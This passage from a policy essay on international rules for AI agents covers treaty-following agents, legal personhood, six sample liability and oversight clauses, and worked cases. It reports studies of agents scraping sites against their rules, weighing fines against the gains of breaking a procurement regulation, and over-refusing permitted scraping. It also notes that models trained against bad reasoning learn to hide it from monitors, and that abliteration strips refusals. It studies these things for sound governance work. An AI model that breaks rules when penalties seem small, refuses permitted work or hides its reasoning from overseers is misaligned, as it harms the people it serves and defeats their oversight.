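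Even with honest records, each government may want its agents to choose whichever defensible reading suits it. The parties can limit this by defining the important terms and setting up a tribunal whose interpretations are final. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases before agents encounter them, ruling, for instance, that registering voters counts as running an election.

#### Who answers when the agent errs

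If the agent misreads the clause and shuts down the server, Maas and Olasunkanmi would attribute its conduct to its state under the existing rules on state responsibility, without making the agent a legal person. Boutin reads those rules as covering only human conduct, so the treaty should expressly attribute the agent's conduct to the state. It should also provide that an agent's interpretation binds nobody, so that a state can't defend a breach by showing that its agent's reading was reasonable.

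The proposal mainly covers agents that governments deploy. For private agents, a treaty could oblige each state to pass a law requiring companies to use treaty-following models, or make the state responsible for every agent that operates from its territory. Governments would probably resist the second option for the same reasons they would resist liability modelled on the rules for rocket launches. Both options are compatible with UNESCO's rule, because a state or a company answers for the harm.

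#### How reliably agents keep to rules

The scheme depends on agents obeying a text they have read. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested this in *ScrapeBench* with a simpler kind of rule. They told six agents to scrape (automatically copy) the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping, and varied the rest of the instruction. They counted an agent as complying with the prohibition if it did not scrape the page.

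| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape the page | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Scrape the page, with the site's rules pasted in | 83.6% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 2.9% |
| The same, with a strong legal warning | 85.9% | 85.7% | 60.6% | 13.8% |
| Scrape the page and ignore the rules | 99.7% | 41.6% | 11.7% | 1.7% |

The second and third rows are closest to treaty-following AI, because the agent can read the text. Even in the best result from those rows, the agent broke the rule on about one site in seven. Claude scored 99.7% in the last row, but it was apparently reacting to the word "ignore" and not applying the rules, because the same instruction also led it to refuse 98.5% of the time on sites that did not prohibit scraping.

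The 180 people in a comparison group complied about as often as the agents did, but were much more likely to refuse when scraping was allowed. A treaty partner who gives up inspections needs something more reliable than human-level compliance. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and an agent might be more likely to comply with a treaty than with a website's terms. However, a ban on scraping is much clearer than most treaty clauses.

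Pressure can also lead an agent to break a rule it would otherwise follow. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. With no other pressure, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400, five still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Demands from managers also caused many violations.

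This result is awkward for treaty drafters because treaties often set out the consequences of a breach, and some models apparently weigh a penalty against the benefits of a breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi want an agent to decide by whether an action is lawful, not by the consequences of a breach for its state. Drafters could put the sanctions in a separate document that the agents don't read, and test each model on the final wording before any state deploys the model.

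In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have stopped many of the purchases. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which training that penalised openly bad reasoning taught models to hide it. A legal text that required developers to train such reasoning away could therefore remove the evidence monitors need.

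Where engineers can block an action, the test results support Osmond and Jego's preference for access limits over a model's own restraint. But a defensive agent may need some access to foreign servers, and engineers can't list every server it must leave alone. Treaty-following would be useful as a second safeguard for the choices that access limits don't cover.

The other state also has to know that the agents are treaty-following. Inspectors could check in data centres that a government still runs the approved model, or compare samples of an agent's legal judgments with those of a certified third-party agent. Both methods require access to a government's systems, so they would bring back some of the intrusion the scheme was meant to avoid.

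### Making the agent a legal person

The European Parliament put legal personality on the political agenda in a February 2017 resolution on robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. One was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. Others were compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund, none of which requires a new kind of person. Parliament also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund.

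In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics argued in an open letter to the Commission that the idea overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality suited robots. They reasoned that a robot with a human being's status would have human rights, and that a company's status presupposes people who direct the company. The Commission did not propose electronic persons, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

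#### Two kinds of person

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain why the two models in the letter are so different. They class a company as a "fictional" person, which the law creates to organise relationships among people and can abolish, and a human being as a "non-fictional" person, whom the law only recognises. International law calls this recognition legal identity, and in most countries it brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. They regard the two categories as mutually exclusive. Even a river with legal personality is a fictional person, because the legal person is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river.

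A provision stating only that an agent "shall have legal personality" leaves open whether the agent has fictional personality or legal identity. Fictional personality could allow the agent to be sued and to hold a bank account. With legal identity, switching the agent off might violate its rights, which would be hard to reconcile with the OECD's requirement that people be able to override or decommission a system that misbehaves.

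#### A fund and a coherent law

The practical argument for legal personality is that a victim could claim against the agent's own assets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* proposes the "A-corp", a company run by AI systems. Agents need computing power whatever their goals, and they would hold it through the A-corp. Courts could then confiscate that computing power or allow its use only while the agents obeyed the law.

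Alexander and colleagues are more concerned with the law's coherence. The law divides the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. It traces harm done by an object, such as a dog bite, back to a subject. This works best when people control the object and can predict what it will do. Alexander and colleagues expect courts to issue convoluted and conflicting rulings as AI systems become less predictable and more like people. They mention people who may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance.

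However, they accept that courts may be able to manage today's liability cases while AI systems remain objects. Their argument is therefore a reason to revisit the question later, but little reason for someone drafting rules for invoice agents to create a new kind of legal person now.

#### A shield with nothing to punish

Suppose an A-corp owns €100,000 in computing credit, and its agent's mistake costs 40 freight customers €30,000 each. If the customers share the assets equally, each gets €2,500. The developer that sold the agent keeps its profits and can argue that the customers have already sued the responsible party. Requiring the A-corp to carry insurance would solve the problem, but the law could just as well require the developer or operator to carry it.

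Legal personhood for agents could also shield large companies from governments. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI over its safeguards on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's agents had been legal persons, the company could have argued that California should sue the agents instead.

Punishing an agent would achieve less than punishing a company. A fine gives a company's managers a reason to take more care, whereas taking away an agent's computing power stops the agent but may not lead its developer to take more care. If 5,000 copies of the invoice agent are running and one breaks into a domain account, the law would also have to decide whether the legal person to punish is that copy, all 5,000 or the model behind them.

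Giving an agent international personality would also separate it from the state that deployed it and so weaken the state's own commitment, according to Maas and Olasunkanmi. They point out that even companies do not generally have international personality.

Electronic persons are incompatible with UNESCO's rule because they would make the AI system responsible. The A-corp is less clearly incompatible, since the legal person would be a company and not the AI system. But it would be a new kind of entity, and UNESCO's text refers to existing entities. It might also have no people behind it, so responsibility would ultimately rest with the machines that run it.

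The A-corp is most attractive for an agent with no identifiable owner, because the victim has nobody else to sue. But courts can already act against property when its owner is unknown, as Alexander and colleagues explain. In the 1828 US case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, the action was against the casks, but nobody concluded that they were legal persons. A text on agents could similarly let a court seize an agent's accounts and computing credit when its owner is unknown, pay the victims from them, and leave the owner liable for the rest if later identified.

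## Writing the clauses and testing them

A drafter can make someone responsible for an agent's acts without giving the agent its own legal status. The six sample clauses below show how, combining ideas from the treaties and proposals on liability, registration and design. No organisation has proposed or adopted these clauses, and every number in them is a placeholder for negotiators to change.

### Singapore's framework as a working model

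Singapore already has detailed guidance for companies that deploy agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's infocomm and media authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", meaning the systems it can reach and what it may do there. Under the framework, each agent should have its own identity, which may need to be linked to a person or department. Companies should record who delegated what to the agent, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

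The framework recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and lets users add limits, such as a maximum price for purchases. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its IT support agent's actions in a similar way. The agent resets passwords by itself, and staff audit the resets every two weeks. It proposes more serious fixes for a person to approve, and it can't change permissions at all. If the shipping firm had used these tiers, its invoice agent could hardly have edited the domain settings alone.

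The framework has two limits as a model for an international text. It is voluntary, and it advises companies to settle their obligations to developers and suppliers by contract, which doesn't help victims who aren't parties to those contracts.

### Six sample clauses

#### Clause 1: definitions

> 1. An AI agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions, in software or in the physical world, without a person approving each one. This definition applies regardless of who or what supplied the system's objectives and whether it follows its instructions.
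> 2. The developer trains or alters the model, or builds the system around it. The operator deploys the agent and sets its permissions. The user gives it an objective in a given case. One person may hold several of these roles.

The definition depends on what the system can do, not on how closely anyone supervises it. Limiting it to "an AI system with a high level of autonomy" would exempt firms that check every step, but an operator could then avoid the definition by switching on an approval screen that nobody reads. Because the wider wording includes harmless agents, such as one that sorts holiday photos, the burdensome duties in Clause 4 depend on what an agent is about to do.

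#### Clause 2: attribution and compensation

> 1. In contract and civil liability, an agent's acts are its operator's acts, whether or not anyone ordered, expected or authorised them. A contracting party cannot rely on a particular act that it knew, or should have known, the operator did not expect.
> 2. If an agent's act harms anyone outside the operator's contracts, the operator shall compensate them without requiring proof of fault. Harm includes loss of money, data or privacy, but not losses from fair competition.
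> 3. If nobody can identify the operator, or the operator cannot pay, the developer shall pay the compensation. Whoever pays may recover from any developer, operator or user who broke Clause 3, according to the effect of the breach.

The operator pays first because it chose the agent's permissions and is usually easier for a victim to find than the developer. The main alternative, "the developer shall compensate", suits harms that better model training would prevent most cheaply, and large developers can afford to pay. But a developer can't see which passwords a customer keeps in shared files, and it would have to insure every use of its model. If the developer must pay when the operator can't, it still has a reason to care who its customers are.

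Governments worried about cost may prefer "the operator shall take reasonable care". That wording would cost careful firms less, but the freight customer would again have to prove what went wrong inside someone else's computers.

#### Clause 3: duties according to control

> 1. The developer shall train and test the agent to stop at restrictions, tell operators how often the agent fails to stop, and correct faults for as long as the developer can. Before publishing a model for download, the developer shall test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed.
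> 2. The operator shall give the agent only the access that its tasks require. Nobody may give an agent access that they do not have themselves.
> 3. The user shall not set an objective or approve a step that the user knows to be unlawful.
> 4. Nothing in these clauses reduces anyone's duties under other law.

Diplomats would find it easier to agree on a sentence making all actors responsible "based on their role". Such wording also lasts, because it doesn't depend on how companies build agents. But it gives a court no way to choose among those actors, which is the problem these clauses are meant to solve. The more specific version also has a gap. Singapore's framework lists companies that supply the connections between agents and other systems, but Clause 3 gives them no duties unless a court counts them as developers.

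The last paragraph guards against a risk that *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025) describes for military AI. Human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, so a new text that asks them only for "bias mitigation" may weaken the older duty. A phrase such as "unintended actions" could similarly weaken existing duties here if a company argued that it excused any action it covered.

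#### Clause 4: oversight

> 1. The operator shall be able to stop the agent within 60 seconds, and to undo any reversible action for 30 days afterwards.
> 2. Before an action that is irreversible, changes permissions or spends more than a set sum, the system shall block the agent until a person approves. One approval may cover a stated batch. Instructing the agent to wait for approval does not satisfy this paragraph.
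> 3. Every three months the operator shall test the stop, undo a sample of actions, and plant 20 faulty requests among those awaiting approval. If reviewers approve more than two of the faulty requests, the operator shall restrict the agent until they pass a new test.

The usual alternative, "appropriate human oversight", can apply in any setting, from a bakery to a hospital, but an inspector can't measure it. According to The Stack, the UN panel's experts worry that the scale and speed of agents are turning human checks into a kind of security theatre. The planted requests are meant to detect this. Reviewers who approve 30% of faulty requests would fail the test about 96% of the time. Those who approve 10% would still fail about a third of the time, so a good team will sometimes have to repeat it.

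The block prevents more harm than the 60-second stop, because an agent can do damage within seconds. For high-risk behaviour, United Nations University likewise prefers blocks and approval gates over prompting a model to ask permission.

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale, although requiring approval for every step would be safer in theory. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can still be excessive. IMDA counts sending messages as irreversible, so without the sentence on batches, the office manager would have to approve eleven invoices one at a time. But a batch approval can become outdated, so Tencent's coding agent asks for approval again when its monitoring flags a suspicious command, even if someone approved that command earlier.

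#### Clause 5: records and incident reports

> 1. The operator shall register the agent and make it send its registration number to every system it connects to.
> 2. The operator shall record the agent's actions, who set its objectives and permissions, and which other agents it instructs or obeys. The operator shall keep the record for two years and give injured people the parts that concern them.
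> 3. The operator shall review the record every seven days, and notify those affected and the national authority within three days of discovering serious harm or unauthorised access. Discovery by any member of staff counts as discovery by the operator.
> 4. The operator shall report near misses to the national authority, which shall keep the operator's name confidential.

If Anthropic had reviewed its records every seven days and notified the Philadelphia police within three days of discovery, the police would have learned of the false tip within ten days instead of 81. (The clause would first have to count a false report to the police as serious harm.)

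Some governments would prefer to write that operators "are encouraged to share" information about incidents. Companies may be more open when they don't fear a penalty, which is why the sample clause keeps near misses confidential. But when someone has been harmed, voluntary reporting is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting, because companies are less likely to volunteer information the more they have to hide.

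#### Clause 6: review

> The parties shall review these clauses every two years. An annex shall contain the numbers and technical tests, and the parties may change it at any time by a two-thirds majority.

At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow about a hundredfold between two reviews. A five-year interval gives companies more certainty but would leave the text far behind the technology. The text could instead lapse unless the parties renew it, which would force them to act, but a deadlock would leave victims with no rule. Singapore updated its framework after four months. Guidance is much easier to update that quickly than a treaty, and the annex is meant to keep some of that speed.

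### Case 1: an agent buys too much abroad

A bakery tells its agent to buy 40 kilograms of pistachios from a foreign supplier for at most €1,000. The price is €25 a kilogram, but falls to €20 for orders of 400 kilograms or more. The agent orders 400 kilograms for €8,000.

Clause 2 binds the bakery to the purchase unless the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake, and a first-time customer's order for 400 kilograms is probably not reason enough. Clause 4 would have prevented the purchase if the bakery had set its €1,000 limit in the payment system as well as in its instruction to the agent. The bakery can recover part of the loss from the developer if the developer never tested whether the agent respects spending limits. Dividing the loss this way is reasonable between two businesses.

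The clauses work less well if the supplier's country hasn't adopted them. Its courts may apply their own law, under which the order might not bind the bakery. Just Security argues that the governance of agents should build on existing international law, but sales between private parties depend heavily on national rules about which country's law applies. The clauses don't change those rules.

The clauses fail outright if the buyer is a private person using a shopping agent hosted by a large company. She connected her bank card, but the company decided which permissions were available, so either could be the operator. If she is the operator, she owes €8,000 for pistachios. If the company is the operator, Clause 2 makes it the buyer even of the 40 kilograms she wanted. A drafter could add: "Where a company hosts an agent for consumers, purchases within the limits a consumer has set bind the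 consumer, and the company answers for the rest." The consumer would then owe at most €1,000.

### Case 2: four agents crash a clinic's server

Four companies each run an agent that books medical appointments for their staff. A clinic's server can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and each agent normally sends 100. One morning the server slows down briefly. Each agent treats the delayed requests as failed and resends them, which raises its rate to 400 a minute. The combined 1,600 requests a minute crash the server, and the clinic loses €24,000.

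One agent alone would have done no harm, because the server can easily handle 400 requests. IMDA lists this kind of disruption among the risks of agents, and warns separately that agents working together can produce outcomes nobody intended.

Clause 5 helps the clinic trace all four operators through the registration numbers in its logs. Causation is still a problem under clause 2, because courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Without any one of the agents, the other three would still have sent 1,200 requests a minute and crashed the server. Each operator can truthfully say that its agent made no difference, so the clinic may recover nothing even though no operator's fault is in question.

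Some legal systems already have special rules for such cases, but a text that relied on them would give different results in different countries. The text could instead provide that "where the acts of several agents together cause harm, each operator owes the injured person the whole sum and may recover the others' shares from them". The clinic could then collect €24,000 from whichever operator it sued, and if the operators' shares were equal, each would ultimately pay €6,000.

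The repair is fair with four agents but not with 4,000. An operator whose agent sent one request in 4,000 might have to pay the whole sum, then try to recover a few euros from each of the thousands of other operators. A drafter could limit the liability of operators with a small share of the traffic to that share, but the clinic would then bear some of the loss. The 60-second stop doesn't help much, because each operator sees only its own agent, which appears to be doing its job.

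### Case 3: a stranger alters a downloadable model

A developer publishes a model that anyone can download. Someone using a false name removes the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, a form of tampering called "abliteration", and uploads the modified version. An agent built on that version copies patient records from a clinic and publishes them.

If a known company ran the agent, the clauses work. That company is the operator and has to compensate the patients, even if it didn't know about the alteration. Its claim against the stranger is probably worthless.

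The clauses fail when nobody can find the operator. The agent sends no registration number, since whoever runs it has no reason to obey Clause 5. Clause 2 then makes "the developer" pay, and under Clause 1 that includes the company that trained the original model as well as the stranger. Read literally, this would make the company pay for anything that anyone in the world did with an altered copy. Few companies could buy insurance for that, so the rule might end downloadable models, including their use in research and by small firms.

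The opposite rule, that a developer is never liable for an alteration, would reward companies for giving up control. A compromise clause could read: "A developer is not liable for another person's alteration if the test under Clause 3 showed that the altered model could not cause serious harm." This gives the developer a reason to test honestly and to keep its most dangerous models off the internet. But the test may miss a risk, and patients whose records leak anyway would have nobody to claim against. Only a compensation fund would help them, perhaps one that developers finance through a levy.

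### Routes into the four texts

| Text | Route | Who has to agree | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Revision by the OECD Council | All members, except any that abstain | Moderate |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Questions about agents in the reporting cycle | UNESCO's governing bodies | Low, but the text stays the same |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Revision by the General Conference | A majority of the states voting | High |
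| General Assembly resolutions | A new resolution | Formally a majority, in practice usually everyone | Low for general wording, high for liability |
| Council of Europe convention | Guidance from the Conference of the Parties | The parties, once the convention is in force | Moderate, and not binding |
| Council of Europe convention | A protocol | Each state that chooses to join | High, but binding |

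The OECD is the best place for the definitions and the division of duties. Its Council revised the Recommendation in November 2023 and again six months later, so a drafter need not wait for the review due by 2029. The EU and the Council of Europe have already copied its wording once. However, OECD recommendations aren't legally binding, so the compensation rule in Clause 2 would only be advice there.

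UNESCO's member states report periodically on how they apply its recommendations. Adding a question such as "who compensates a person harmed by an agent's unexpected act?" to those reports would show which governments have a rule, without reopening the text. Reopening it could take a long time. UNESCO didn't revise its 1974 recommendation on education for peace until 2023.

It is hard to find wording that every member of the General Assembly accepts. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, said in July 2026 that agreement among its 193 members is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Assembly has still adopted resolutions on AI, but they require little of governments. Incident reports are the most promising subject, because resolution 78/265 already encourages them. The Global Dialogue is unlikely to produce a treaty, and according to GDN Online it is not intended to.

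Only a protocol to the convention could make Clause 2 binding, and the convention itself has to enter into force first. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, explain that framework conventions set general duties first and add specific protocols later, and that many have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that keeps a wide scope but includes specific obligations wherever states already agree. For agents, this favours starting with the stop mechanism and incident reports, but governments might sign those and never return to compensation.

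### Two openings in late 2026

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

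Clauses 4 and 5 clearly fit this agenda, but compensation isn't among its starting points. Guterres came closer to addressing compensation the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI systems and that AI must not become "a convenient alibi". A drafter could cite these remarks to support the rule that unexpected acts still count as the operator's.

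The deadline is ambitious because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, leaving his successor to pursue it, and because governments are divided among rival initiatives. In September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. That month, President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

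France launched its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and was still open to new signatures. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

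The declaration makes all actors responsible "based on their role", so it has the same gap as UNESCO's paragraph 42. Some of its other commitments are more specific. Developers promise to be able to halt any model they control, even one still in training or used only by their own staff. That would cover a research model that never leaves the company, which the Council of Europe convention may exempt. It would not cover the altered model in the third case, because the developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The signatories acknowledge the risk of abliteration and want to preserve the benefits of downloadable models, but do not specify who bears the loss when the two conflict.

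In the declaration's most useful sentence for a drafter, policy makers recognise that the law needs to clarify who is accountable for "large-scale damages", including harm that crosses borders. Their two reasons are protecting the people affected and giving AI companies legal certainty. A rule that names the payer in advance would do both, so governments that signed the declaration will find it hard to reject Clause 2 in principle. But they have recognised the need only for large-scale damage, which would cover an agent that crashed hospital systems in three countries but not the intrusion into the flat applicant's medical records.
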